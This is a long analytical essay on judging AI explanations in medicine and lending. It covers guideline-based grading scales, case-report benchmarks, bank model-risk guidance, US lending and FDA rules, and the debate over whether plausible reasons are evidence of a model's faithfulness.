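An AI's citation of a guideline is also a poor substitute for checking the guideline. Tan and colleagues extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and used them to test eight language models released between April 2024 and August 2025. Depending on the model, they recognised 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations that came up in conversation, but correctly named the guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. They followed the recommendation in 21.8% to 63.2% of conversations. Newer models may do better, but a model that recognises a recommendation may still fail to apply it or may attribute it to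 the wrong guideline.

### Turning faults into a score

Someone still has to decide how much each fault matters. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model the correct path through a guideline and has it grade another model's reasoning from 0 to 5. Reasoning gets a 3 if it is partly aligned but misses an important criterion, branch or action, and a 1 if it mostly follows the wrong path or contradicts the correct one. The Ménière's explanation fits both descriptions, so two careful graders could give it different marks.

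Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, grade by clinical severity instead:

| Score | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | Matches the recommendation or is an appropriate alternative |
| 3 | Minor deviation | Not ideal, but safe |
| 2 | Moderate deviation | An omission or poor choice that matters clinically but puts the patient in no immediate serious danger |
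| 1 | Major deviation | A treatment the patient should not have, a dangerous dose, or a missed sign that her life is at risk |

The grader considers the worst category first, so a long list of correct steps can't outweigh a dangerous one. Bergamaschi and colleagues used the scale to grade management plans, not the reasons that models gave for them, so their results are evidence more about guidelines as a yardstick than about explanations.

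A language model turned 436 monographs from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, into criteria and treatment trees. Other software checked these against the source and then generated patient scenarios. On the main set of 3,200 scenarios, the best Gemini model produced an acceptable plan 83.1% of the time without outside help.

The same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded the plans. It gave exactly the same score as physicians on 178 of 200 plans, or 89%, but the researchers had tuned its instructions on the same 200 scenarios. The physicians had also rated only one of those plans a major deviation. The 89% is therefore very weak evidence on whether the grader would catch a dangerous plan, which is the main purpose of a severity scale.

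Basing a test on a published standard doesn't always let outsiders inspect it either. BMJ licenses the monographs, so Bergamaschi and colleagues cannot currently release the scenarios derived from them. They did publish their prompts and methods, so an outsider can repeat the procedure on another guideline but can't check whether the software turned a particular BMJ recommendation into a fair criterion.

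Guidelines can also differ, so somebody must choose which one to use as the standard. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared a US edition with an international one on 82 topics and generated 731 scenarios in which the recommendations differed, so the same plan could be right under one edition and wrong under the other. When given no guideline text, the models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher against the US standard than against the international one.

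The same study contains a better test of whether a model uses a guideline. The researchers put a superseded edition, or one from the wrong region, into the models' instructions. Every model then scored lower than it had with no guideline. This is a kind of perturbation test, and it shows that the supplied text influenced the plans, which comparing a finished explanation with a guideline could not have shown. But the result is an average over many plans, so it doesn't show whether the reasons given for any particular plan were accurate.

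### Long explanations and agreement between graders

Nine primary care physicians also wrote plans for 200 of the scenarios. Only 50.5% of their plans were acceptable on the four-point scale, rising to 70.0% after the physicians read an AI recommendation and revised them. The first figure does not establish that half of the original plans were bad medicine. More than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care, and doctors usually write short notes that set out the next few steps. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests and may favour responses that read like a checklist.

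Explanations can have the same problem. An explanation that mentions every condition in a guideline will have few omissions, even if the model used none of them to reach its answer. Counting unsupported steps doesn't help if every condition mentioned comes from the guideline.

Human graders still disagree somewhat when they use a guideline. In the Ménière's study, two raters agreed on 50 of 51 responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be 0 if one rater accepted all 51 and the other rejected one. It would be about 0.66 if both rejected the same response and one of them also rejected another. With so few rejections, agreement on 50 of 51 is compatible with either value.

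A recommendation can match a guideline and still leave out much of what clinicians care about. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases in which a language model had recommended a form of breathing support. They found 95% of the recommendations consistent with European and American guidelines, but agreed with the model in only 65% of cases. In three cases the explanation contained errors they considered clinically significant, and in six the model had left out important information. A developer who compared only the final recommendation with the guideline would have missed these faults.

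### Matching a past case's reasons or its outcome

A case record offers two possible standards, the clinician's documented reasoning and the eventual outcome. Suppose a doctor recorded a cough, fever and crackles in the lung and diagnosed pneumonia, but laboratory tests later showed tuberculosis. An AI explanation that cites the same three findings and concludes pneumonia would match the doctor's reasoning but not the outcome. An explanation that mentions weight loss and concludes tuberculosis would do the opposite. A developer's claim that explanations "agree with past cases" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer specifies which standard was used.

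Many case records contain too little reasoning to compare with an AI's explanation. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* compared the advice of OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with the documented decisions of a multidisciplinary cancer team. The team's entries averaged 79 characters, while o1's answers averaged 1,359 and DeepSeek-R1's 697. An entry that short has room for a treatment and perhaps one reason. Reviewers can use it to check whether a model chose the same treatment as the team, but not to check most of the model's explanation.

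Past cases can also conflict with guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* tested a language model against both standards on 30 cases. In 17, the model and the hospital's tumour board both followed the German guidelines completely. The model was more likely to depart from the guidelines in cases where the board did, which the researchers attribute to complex cases and treatments that leave room for discretion. An explanation that agrees with the board may therefore contradict the guidelines. The developer needs to say in advance which standard takes priority, because being free to choose afterwards would remove the advantage of a fixed yardstick.

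Outcomes depend less on a clinician's opinion, but they check the system's conclusion and may reveal little about how it got there. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests whether language models carry out the steps of a clinical task as well as reach the diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right 90.7% of the time but fully solved only 29.4% of the tasks. It covered 89.9% of the required questions but scored 44.1% for using the required tools. The benchmark scores the models' actions, so it isn't direct evidence about their stated reasons, but it does show how much a test of outcomes can miss.

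Past outcomes are more informative when an explanation relies on a general claim. Suppose a bank's fraud system flags a transfer, and the explanation given is that the payee is new and the amount is over £5,000. The bank finds 400 past transfers with both features, of which 12, or 3%, were fraudulent. If the rate for all transfers is 0.1%, transfers with both features are 30 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average transfer. This gives an investigator reason to take the warning seriously, even though 97% of such transfers were honest. But the bank would have found the same 3% rate if the system had actually flagged the transfer because of the time of day.

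### Benchmarks built from published case reports

Medical case reports are a richer source than hospital records because their authors usually explain how they reached a diagnosis. For MedCaseReasoning, Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", which doctors use for the list of possible diagnoses. They used a language model, o4-mini, to turn each report into a description of the patient, a list of the author's reasons and a final diagnosis. They then removed weak cases using o4-mini's quality ratings and a check by a second model. This left 14,489 cases, and they set aside 897 of the better-reasoned ones for testing.

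Four board-certified physicians checked 100 randomly selected cases. They found no invented details in 98%. In 92%, the diagnosis was faithful to the report and could reasonably be inferred from the description. The reasons were faithful and clinically relevant in 93%, so even after filtering, the reference reasoning was unsatisfactory in about 7% of cases.

The benchmark's main measure of reasoning is *reasoning recall*. For a case with reference reasons *R* and a model whose written reasoning contains the set *T*,

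recall = |*R* ∩ *T*| / |*R*|,

and the benchmark averages this over all cases. In one example, a patient with Wilson disease, an inherited disorder of copper metabolism, had developed psychosis after a liver transplant. The case report ruled out three explanations: a recurrence of the Wilson disease, an effect of the transplant drug tacrolimus, and substance use or another medical condition. A small Llama model covered one of the three, for a recall of 1/3, and gave the wrong diagnosis. After Wu and colleagues had trained it on other case reports, it covered all three and correctly diagnosed schizophrenia.

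The trained model still reasons oddly. It rules out liver rejection from missed tacrolimus doses because the patient's tacrolimus level was low, but a doctor would expect a low level if the patient had missed doses. The mistake does not lower the score, because recall measures only how many of the reference reasons appear. Wu and colleagues chose not to measure precision because a case report may omit valid reasons, and a model shouldn't lose marks for finding them.

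| Model | Reasoning recall | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | not available | 47.0% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 59.0% | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7% | 24.8% | 38.2% |
| MedReason-8B, trained on case reports | 52.2% | 30.3% | 50.1% |

These results date from May 2025, and current models are considerably stronger. Wu and colleagues could not score o3's reasoning because OpenAI did not make all of it available. For the other models, they scored the reasoning from a correct attempt if at least one of ten attempts was correct, so the recall figures are probably higher than a model's usual recall.

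Models with higher recall tended to be more accurate (*r* = 0.71), which somewhat supports the idea that clinicians' reasons are a useful guide to a model's quality. But the correlation comes from only a few models, and recall was even more closely related to the length of the reasoning (*r* = 0.79). Training on case reports raised both recall and accuracy, including accuracy on separate cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This suggests the models learned something useful about diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they reached each answer by the steps they wrote down, since training on clinicians' reasons also teaches a model to write like a clinician.

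Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, measure more than recall. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases from reports published after July 2024. GPT-4o extracted the reference reasoning from the reports' discussion sections. It also did the scoring, by splitting each model's reasoning into steps and calculating three figures:

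- efficiency, the share of steps that add something towards the answer;
- factuality, the share of those useful steps that agree with medical knowledge;
- completeness, the share of the case report's reasons that the model included.

Given all the test results, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 98.2% for factuality and 83.3% for completeness on diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy, at 89.8%. On treatment, most models still scored above 95% for factuality, but DeepSeek-R1's plans agreed with the reference only 30.5% of the time. A model can evidently make true statements and still recommend a different treatment from the one the doctors gave.

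Four evaluators checked GPT-4o's scoring on 100 samples for each of its three judgements and found it right on 98% for efficiency, 99% for factuality and 90% for completeness. However, GPT-4o judges a step's factuality by searching the web and summarising the top three pages. Even if the case report is fixed in advance, the search results can change, so the same explanation could receive a different factuality score a month later.

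### What the rubrics leave out

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the available scoring schemes in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a preprint revised in October 2026. No scheme covered all six things they looked for: how well a response frames the patient's problem, follows events over time, handles a changed fact, weighs diagnoses and treatments, expresses uncertainty, and reflects the process that produced the answer.

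Existing tests best cover framing the problem and weighing the options. The one dedicated test found for events over time, TIMER-Eval, checks whether a model keeps events in the right order, but not whether it identifies when a later record has replaced an earlier one. Tests of uncertainty and changed facts use single documents or short paired cases, not the long, changing records of real patients.

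Faithfulness has the weakest coverage. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that removed reasoning steps to see whether the answer changed, and it used multiple-choice questions. They describe MedR-Bench as a partial proxy for reasoning quality because it compares written reasons with a reference and does not test whether those reasons caused the answer. They think a better rubric can't solve this, because testing faithfulness requires changing the model or its inputs, not just checking what the model wrote.

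Their review also shows why an overall score can mislead. They cite work by Ismail and colleagues, who wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult clinical scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential for safety. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the total score when a response misses a safety-critical item. They also cite an audit of 21 automated judges in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. The 89% agreement in the Google study is a raw figure, so it deserves the same caution.

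Jiang and colleagues did not conduct a systematic review. One person screened the sources, and they kept no complete search log, so they may have missed relevant rubrics. Their main point about faithfulness doesn't depend on having found every rubric, since it applies to any scheme based only on the finished text.

### Bank supervision and lending law

Banks have used past outcomes to check models for much longer than hospitals have used language models. The current US guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding.

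A bank assesses a model's *conceptual soundness* by examining its design, including its assumptions, data and the judgements of its developers. According to the guidance, a theoretical assessment may be impractical for some models, and alternatives include "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. Explanations can therefore be part of validation. But the passage includes no test for whether an explanation is accurate, so a bank could use a list of factors that looks sensible to its credit officers but does not describe the model.

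*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what happened, for example by checking how many borrowers the model rated as safe later defaulted. The guidance also recommends it for evaluating expert judgement when a model's design relies heavily on that judgement. Medical studies of explanations usually have experts judge the model, whereas outcomes analysis uses past results to check the experts. It can show that their assumptions predict defaults badly, but not which factors the model used to refuse a particular loan.

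The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not apply to a chatbot's written argument for refusing a loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In November the OCC published a separate framework for these systems. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it is for examiners and imposes no new requirements on banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) likewise describes the framework's language as largely permissive.

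US lending law is more demanding about reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. The regulation's official commentary has long required those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The reasons must therefore be faithful even if they seem implausible, and a lender can't replace the real reason with one a credit expert would find more convincing. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose a car's age if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

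The commentary still leaves some choice, because it has long accepted more than one method for selecting the principal reasons from a credit score. Suppose an applicant receives 20 points for income and 10 for length of credit history. Applicants who only just passed averaged 30 and 25, while all applicants averaged 35 and 20. Compared with those who only just passed, the applicant falls short by 10 points on income and 15 on credit history. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15 on income and 10 on credit history. The two methods would put different factors first, but both lists of reasons would accurately describe the scorecard.

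Anyone at the bank can look up the points on a scorecard, but with a more complex model the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed, usually with a feature attribution. A credit officer's approval of the resulting list doesn't show that the estimate is right.

Technical standards also distinguish a reason people can use from one that is true of the system. In its 2021 report IR 8312, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" separate principles. An explanation is meaningful if its intended audience can understand it, and accurate if it correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. The institute also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A lender's well-argued justification could have counted as an explanation under the March 2025 draft of the newer ISO/IEC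 specification. The same justification could still have failed Regulation B if the lender had refused the loan for another reason.

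## The view that an explanation need only be a checkable justification

Someone whose bank has turned down her loan wants to know why, and a good argument that played no part in the decision is no use to her. A doctor choosing a drug, however, needs to know whether it is right for her patient, which depends on the patient and on medicine, not on the software. Some researchers conclude that AI systems that advise professionals should give them good reasons they can check, whether or not those reasons produced the advice.

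A program that recommends antibiotics might suggest trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common choice, for a woman with a bladder infection and cite three findings: burning and frequent urination, no hospital stay in the past three months, and no antibiotics in that time. The last two matter because hospital stays and earlier antibiotics make resistant bacteria more likely. The doctor can confirm all three by talking to the patient and checking her record. On this view, the explanation is adequate even if the program actually picked the drug because the clinic prescribes it most, since the findings are still true and support the drug equally well.

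In the ISO/IEC draft's terms, the three findings are a justification for the decision but not its rationale. Mathematicians make a similar distinction when they check a proof without asking how its author first guessed the theorem.

### The dispute over expert systems

The argument is older than machine learning. In the 1970s a program called MYCIN recommended antibiotics by applying rules written with the help of specialists, and it explained its advice by listing the rules it had used. Such a list is faithful, but it may not help a doctor much. If a rule bars tetracycline for children under eight, the list shows that the child's age triggered the rule, but not that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. The program can apply the rule without that fact, but the doctor needs it, for example when an infection is dangerous enough to justify the risk of stained teeth. An explanation that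 includes the fact has to go beyond what the program did.

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, complained that most explanations were little more than a trace of the program's steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it. Their alternative left the expert system unchanged and added a separate process. After the system reached a conclusion, this process built a new causal chain from the data to that conclusion. The chain could draw on additional knowledge of the field and did not have to follow the system's own steps.

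William Swartout, Johanna Moore and Cécile Paris, who worked on a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, insisted on fidelity instead. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed fidelity first, saying that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning to earn trust. They wanted the system to generate its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve problems. They ruled out text that programmers had written in advance, because nobody could be sure it would still match the program after the program changed.

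Swartout, Paris and Moore also wanted justifications. *Explanations in knowledge systems* describes how their framework captured the parts of a system's design needed to justify its actions. Developers recorded facts about the field and general problem-solving strategies, and the framework derived the working rules from them. In the tetracycline example, the fact about teeth would be part of the knowledge behind the rule, so an explanation could cite it and still be faithful.

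This solution is hard to apply to a neural network because developers do not write its rules or record a reason for each one. They may therefore have to choose between describing accurately how the model works and giving a useful argument for its advice.

### Explanatory AI

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose a modern version of the view, which they call Explanatory AI. They think conventional explanation methods suit developers and auditors, who ask how a model arrived at its output. Practitioners mostly ask why a recommendation makes sense, and a language model can explain that in ordinary words that fit the patient and the task.

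Part of Meske and colleagues' evidence comes from interviewing six AI experts, and from interviewing six nursing staff in German home care and observing them at work. The nursing staff never said they wanted to understand how an algorithm worked. They wanted practical examples and help justifying what they wrote in patients' records. This is a small group, and people may need information about a model that they do not think to ask for. Meske and colleagues also drew sample screens to illustrate their ideas but have not tested them with users.

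They don't abandon faithfulness, which they call fidelity. They distinguish five qualities that an explanation may need:

| Quality | What it requires | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | It makes sense to the user | The user's understanding and situation |
| Fidelity | It matches the basis it claims to represent | The decision model, or the source evidence |
| Truthfulness | Its statements are correct | The facts |
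| Domain validity | It agrees with accepted professional knowledge | Clinical or other professional standards |
| Actionability | It supports a responsible decision | The decision at hand |

The antibiotic explanation is truthful if the patient has had no recent antibiotics, and it has domain validity if doctors accept that this makes resistance less likely. Its fidelity depends on how the hospital uses the AI. When Explanatory AI explains another model's output, the factors it presents as decisive must have been decisive for that model. It may leave out secondary factors but not add reasons the model did not use. An explanation that cites three findings when the model just picked the clinic's usual drug would lack fidelity.

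A standalone system is tested differently. Its claims must be traceable to source evidence and professional knowledge, but the internal computation of the language model that writes them is not part of the test. This is the only case in which Meske and colleagues accept the view that sound, checkable reasons are enough.

A chatbot that both chooses the antibiotic and writes the reasons doesn't fit neatly into either category. Meske and colleagues describe standalone systems as explaining professional knowledge independently of any particular AI decision. Yet one of their sample screens shows an assistant recommending a wound dressing and giving clinical reasons for it. If the chatbot counts as the decision model, its stated reasons must be the ones that determined its choice, whereas they need only be well sourced if it counts only as the explainer.

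### Independent review in US law

US law uses a related idea to decide which software to regulate as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
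3. It supports a health care professional's decision or provides her with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition, however good its heat maps are, but antibiotic software can pass. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Recommending only one option would normally fail the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

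This version of the guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. It is not binding, and developers may make independent review possible in other ways. The table shows what the FDA recommends they disclose, with invented details for the bladder infection example.

| Recommended disclosure | What the antibiotic software might show |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Helps doctors treat bladder infections in women; not for emergencies |
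| Required inputs, their relevance and quality | Symptoms, hospital stays and prescriptions from the past three months |
| General method, data and validation results | A statistical model, the clinics that supplied its data, and how often its choices proved suitable |
| Relevant facts about the patient, including what is missing | No access to prescriptions from other clinics |

According to the guidance, it also helps to show how the software applied its logic to the particular patient, for instance by matching her data to the criteria in a guideline.

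The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the evidence for it or the process that produced it, and the FDA's examples include both. In one, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because doctors cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations", which is information about the software. In another, a program that ranks treatments for depression fails because it does not supply the full clinical studies or identify those that best match the patient, which is information about the evidence.

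However, the FDA does not recommend any test of whether the variables displayed are the ones the software used. At a March town hall, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official was asked about large language models. He replied that software based on one may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review, but that the agency has no specific recommendations on what usability testing would demonstrate this. A language model could therefore give a doctor sound, well-sourced reasons for a choice it had made in some other way, and the recommended disclosures might not reveal this.

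### Checking the antibiotic recommendation

Suppose the doctor has plenty of time and the patient's full record. She confirms the three findings, then looks for anything that counts against the drug, such as an allergy, kidney disease, an interaction with another medicine, or an earlier urine culture with resistant bacteria, and finds nothing. The justification view is right in this case, because she now has good reasons to prescribe the drug and would have no reason to change the prescription if she later learned that the program had simply picked the clinic's usual drug.

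Much of her work, though, went into looking for facts that the program had not mentioned. A reader of a mathematical proof can skip this step, because no additional fact can make a valid proof invalid. In medicine, an omitted fact can change the conclusion. If a culture from two months ago had grown bacteria resistant to the drug, the three findings would still be true and still count in its favour, but the recommendation would be a poor one.

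A program that searches only for supporting facts can find some for almost any drug. If 80% of its recommendations are right, and it can find three supporting facts for 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, seeing three such facts raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 80% to only about 82%. The program could instead be required to report the same items every time, including allergies, interactions, kidney function and the latest culture. If all of them are favourable for 95% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones, a favourable report raises the chance from 80% to about 93%.

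Supporters of the justification view can therefore deal with much of the selection problem without asking how the model works. They can require every explanation to include a fixed list of facts, whether or not those facts support the recommendation. Meske and colleagues let professionals and the organisation using the system decide which factors it must always show.

The list of inputs that the FDA recommends is also useful, but it is not the same thing. If cultures are not on the list, the doctor knows to look for one. If they are, but the written reasons leave out the bad result, the list could reassure her that the program has dealt with it. Experiments are needed to test whether clinicians would notice the omission.

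The doctor may also be unable to check, for example because the earlier culture is at another hospital or because the patient has septic shock and needs antibiotics within the hour. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It also says that time pressure increases *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it comes with a full set of reasons.

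The 6 January version had already moved time pressure from the third condition to the fourth, but the National Law Review noticed leftover wording under the third. The 29 January version deleted that wording, a reference to time-critical decisions. It still didn't settle which decisions are time-critical, a gap the law firm Covington had pointed out in its summary of the earlier version, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

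The FDA's guidance treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours as too urgent for independent review. But at the town hall, the FDA official said that not every recommendation about harm within 24 hours is too urgent, and that an acute care setting doesn't by itself make it so. People can also lack time to review explanations in less urgent work. In the German study, Meske and colleagues noted that during busy periods home-care staff wanted only "the bottom line".

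### From one approval to the next

A doctor who has checked 50 of a program's recommendations and found them all sound may well check the next one less carefully. She has some grounds for this if those 50 patients were a random sample of the patients she will go on to treat, because 50 recommendations without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 6%. This argument relies only on the program's record, so it would hold even if the program gave no reasons.

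She then moves to a nursing home where resistant bacteria are more common, but the program still recommends the clinic's usual drug and cites symptoms and the absence of recent antibiotics. The 50 recommendations she approved were for patients for whom that drug was a good choice. If the program had been weighing each patient's risk of resistance, its success at the clinic would be some reason to expect it to adapt to the nursing home. But it was picking the usual drug, so its success is little evidence of how it will do there. The written reasons would look the same either way, so she would need to know how the model works to tell the difference.

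She could avoid the problem by checking every recommendation from scratch, but that might take as long as choosing the drug herself. Or she could ask for results from other nursing homes. The FDA recommends that developers describe their data and validation studies partly so that professionals can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. But if she relied on those results, she would be trusting the program because of its tests rather than its reasons.

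## The view that plausibility is no evidence about the model

The doctor in the nursing home could agree with every reason the program gave and still not know that it was just picking the clinic's usual drug. Some critics conclude from cases like hers that agreement with an explanation is no evidence about the model, and that developers should stop using agreement to judge explanation methods. Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh argue this at length in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* The May 2025 version of their paper counts 62 of the 181 papers (34.3%) in Nauta and colleagues' review as measuring plausibility, while the 2023 version counted 68.

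### What an explanation has to match

Their central claim is that the *ground truth* for an AI explanation, the standard for judging it right or wrong, is the model's own decision process, because the explanation is supposed to give the reasons for the model's prediction. A radiologist's reasons for diagnosing pneumonia come from her own decision process. Her reasons and the model's may overlap, for instance if both relied on the opacity in the lobe, but that doesn't make hers the standard for the model's.

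One objection to this view is that models learn from people. Radiologists often label the training films, so some of their knowledge presumably ends up in the model. Jin and colleagues accept that a model draws on training data and human knowledge, but reply that it never captures either completely. If it did, it would make no mistakes. Users need explanations largely to find where the model departs from what people know, and comparing explanations with human reasons penalises those that reveal these departures.

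They therefore compare an explanation method to a peer reviewer, or to a red team that attacks a company's software to find its weaknesses. If a company paid its red team according to how reassuring the reports were, the team would soon write reassuring reports even when the software was insecure.

Plausibility seems a natural test because it works fairly well on people. When a doctor explains a diagnosis, her colleagues assume that the reasons she gives played some part in how she reached it, and that good reasons usually go with a good diagnosis. Jin and colleagues think developers have to establish both points for an AI system by testing it. They can check the first with a faithfulness test, which examines whether the explanation reflects the system's decision process, and the second by finding out whether plausible explanations mostly accompany right answers. A plausible explanation for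 a wrong answer is a *misleading explanation*, whether or not it is faithful.

Jin and colleagues say that a wrong conclusion with plausible reasons is always logically invalid. That standard is too strict for medicine, where reasons seldom prove a diagnosis. Cough, fever and lung crackles are good reasons to diagnose pneumonia, even in a patient who turns out to have tuberculosis. A model that relied on sound reasons and described them accurately would still produce some misleading explanations, so developers can only try to make them rare.

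Even if plausibility isn't the ground truth about the model, it could still be evidence, as a chest X-ray is for pneumonia. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that plausibility metrics can't provide useful information about the model's inner mechanism, because people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. But a plausibility score compares that knowledge with an explanation, which may depend on the model. Jin and colleagues make a more careful argument that takes this into account.

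### The causal diagram

The argument uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

- the model and the explanation method produce the explanation;
- the explanation and the human's own explanation produce the plausibility score;
- the explanation and the model produce the faithfulness score.

In this diagram, the only connection between the two scores runs through the explanation. Someone who already has the explanation therefore learns nothing about its faithfulness from its plausibility score. With *F* for faithfulness, *P* for plausibility and *E* for the explanation,

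Pr(*F* | *E*, *P*) = Pr(*F* | *E*).

Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness, but that doesn't follow. Suppose that, of 100 pneumonia models, 80 rely on the opacity in the lobe and 20 on the hospital's label. Nine times out of ten, a mapping tool highlights the feature the model relied on, and the rest of the time it highlights the other one.

| | Map covers the lobe | Map covers the label |
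|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the opacity** | 72 | 8 |
| **Model relies on the label** | 2 | 18 |

A radiologist approves the 74 maps that cover the lobe and rejects the other 26. Of the maps she approves, 72 (97%) are faithful, compared with 18 (69%) of those she rejects. Her approval is therefore evidence that a map is faithful. It is also evidence about the model, because it raises from 80% to 97% the chance that the model relies on the opacity. The equation still holds, since anyone who can see that a map covers the lobe learns nothing more from her approval.

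The diagram shows only that a plausibility score adds nothing once the explanation is known. The explanation may still carry information about the model, and a developer who shows a radiologist a map is relying on the information in that map.

How much information the map carries depends on the tool. A tool might highlight the lobe whatever the model used. The radiologist would then approve all 100 maps, and her approval would tell her nothing new, since 80 of the 100 models would rely on the opacity, as before. She can't tell from a single map of a lobe which kind of tool produced it. Her approval is therefore evidence about the model only if the tool's maps change with what the model uses, and her opinion of the maps can't establish that. The critics' case supports the claim that approval alone can't validate an explanation, but not the stronger claim that approval is never evidence.

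The diagram also leaves out any other connection between the radiologist and the model. If radiologists labelled the training films, their knowledge helped shape both the model and her explanation. That would be some reason to expect the model and her explanation to use similar features, even before anyone saw a map. The reason may be weak, since the COVID-19 networks relied on letters at the side of the film.

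### When a doctor with an AI beats both

A hospital may care less about how the model reaches its decisions than about whether explanations help its doctors. Jin and colleagues set a demanding standard for this, *complementary performance*, where a person using the AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. According to their first theorem, the person and AI together can never meet this standard if the plausibility of explanations is independent of whether the AI is right.

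Suppose an AI is right on 85% of X-rays and a radiologist on 80%. She either accepts the AI's answer or uses her own, and she is still right 80% of the time on the films where she rejects the AI's answer. Out of 2,000 films, the AI gets 1,700 right and 300 wrong. The table compares her results if she accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones with her results if the explanations help her tell them apart.

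| | Accepts 90% of all answers | Accepts 95% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 1,530 | 1,615 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 270 | 150 |
| AI answers rejected | 200 | 235 |
| Rejected films she gets right herself | 160 | 188 |
| Total right | 1,690 (84.5%) | 1,803 (about 90%) |

If she accepts answers indiscriminately, her accuracy is a weighted average of 85% and 80%, which can't exceed 85%. She still does better than she would unaided, so persuasive explanations can raise a doctor's accuracy when the AI is better at diagnosis. Jin and colleagues object that the hospital could have done at least as well by using the AI alone. Misleading explanations also undermine the doctor's ability to judge for herself.

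The second theorem gives the conditions for doing better than both. Let *R* be the share of right AI answers that the person accepts and *W* the share of wrong ones. If her accuracy on rejected cases is always *h*, then

*t* = *h* + *m*(1 − *h*)*R* − *h*(1 − *m*)*W*.

Accepting a right answer helps only where she would have been wrong, and accepting a wrong answer hurts only where she would have been right. Requiring *t* to exceed both *h* and *m* gives the theorem's two conditions:

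- if *h* ≥ *m*, then *R* > *kW*;
- if *m* > *h*, then *R* > *kW* + (*m* − *h*) / [*m*(1 − *h*)],

where *k* = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *h*)]. For the radiologist, this works out at *R* > 0.71*W* + 0.29. If she accepts half of the AI's wrong answers, she has to accept more than about 65% of its right ones. If she accepts 90% of the wrong ones, she has to accept more than about 93% of the right ones. In every case *R* has to be greater than *W*, so the explanations must, on average, look more convincing when the AI is right.

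Jin and colleagues also ran simulations, and the results agreed with both theorems. But the simulations generated the people's and the AI's answers from preset accuracies and assumed that acceptance depends on plausibility, so they check the algebra but can't show how doctors behave.

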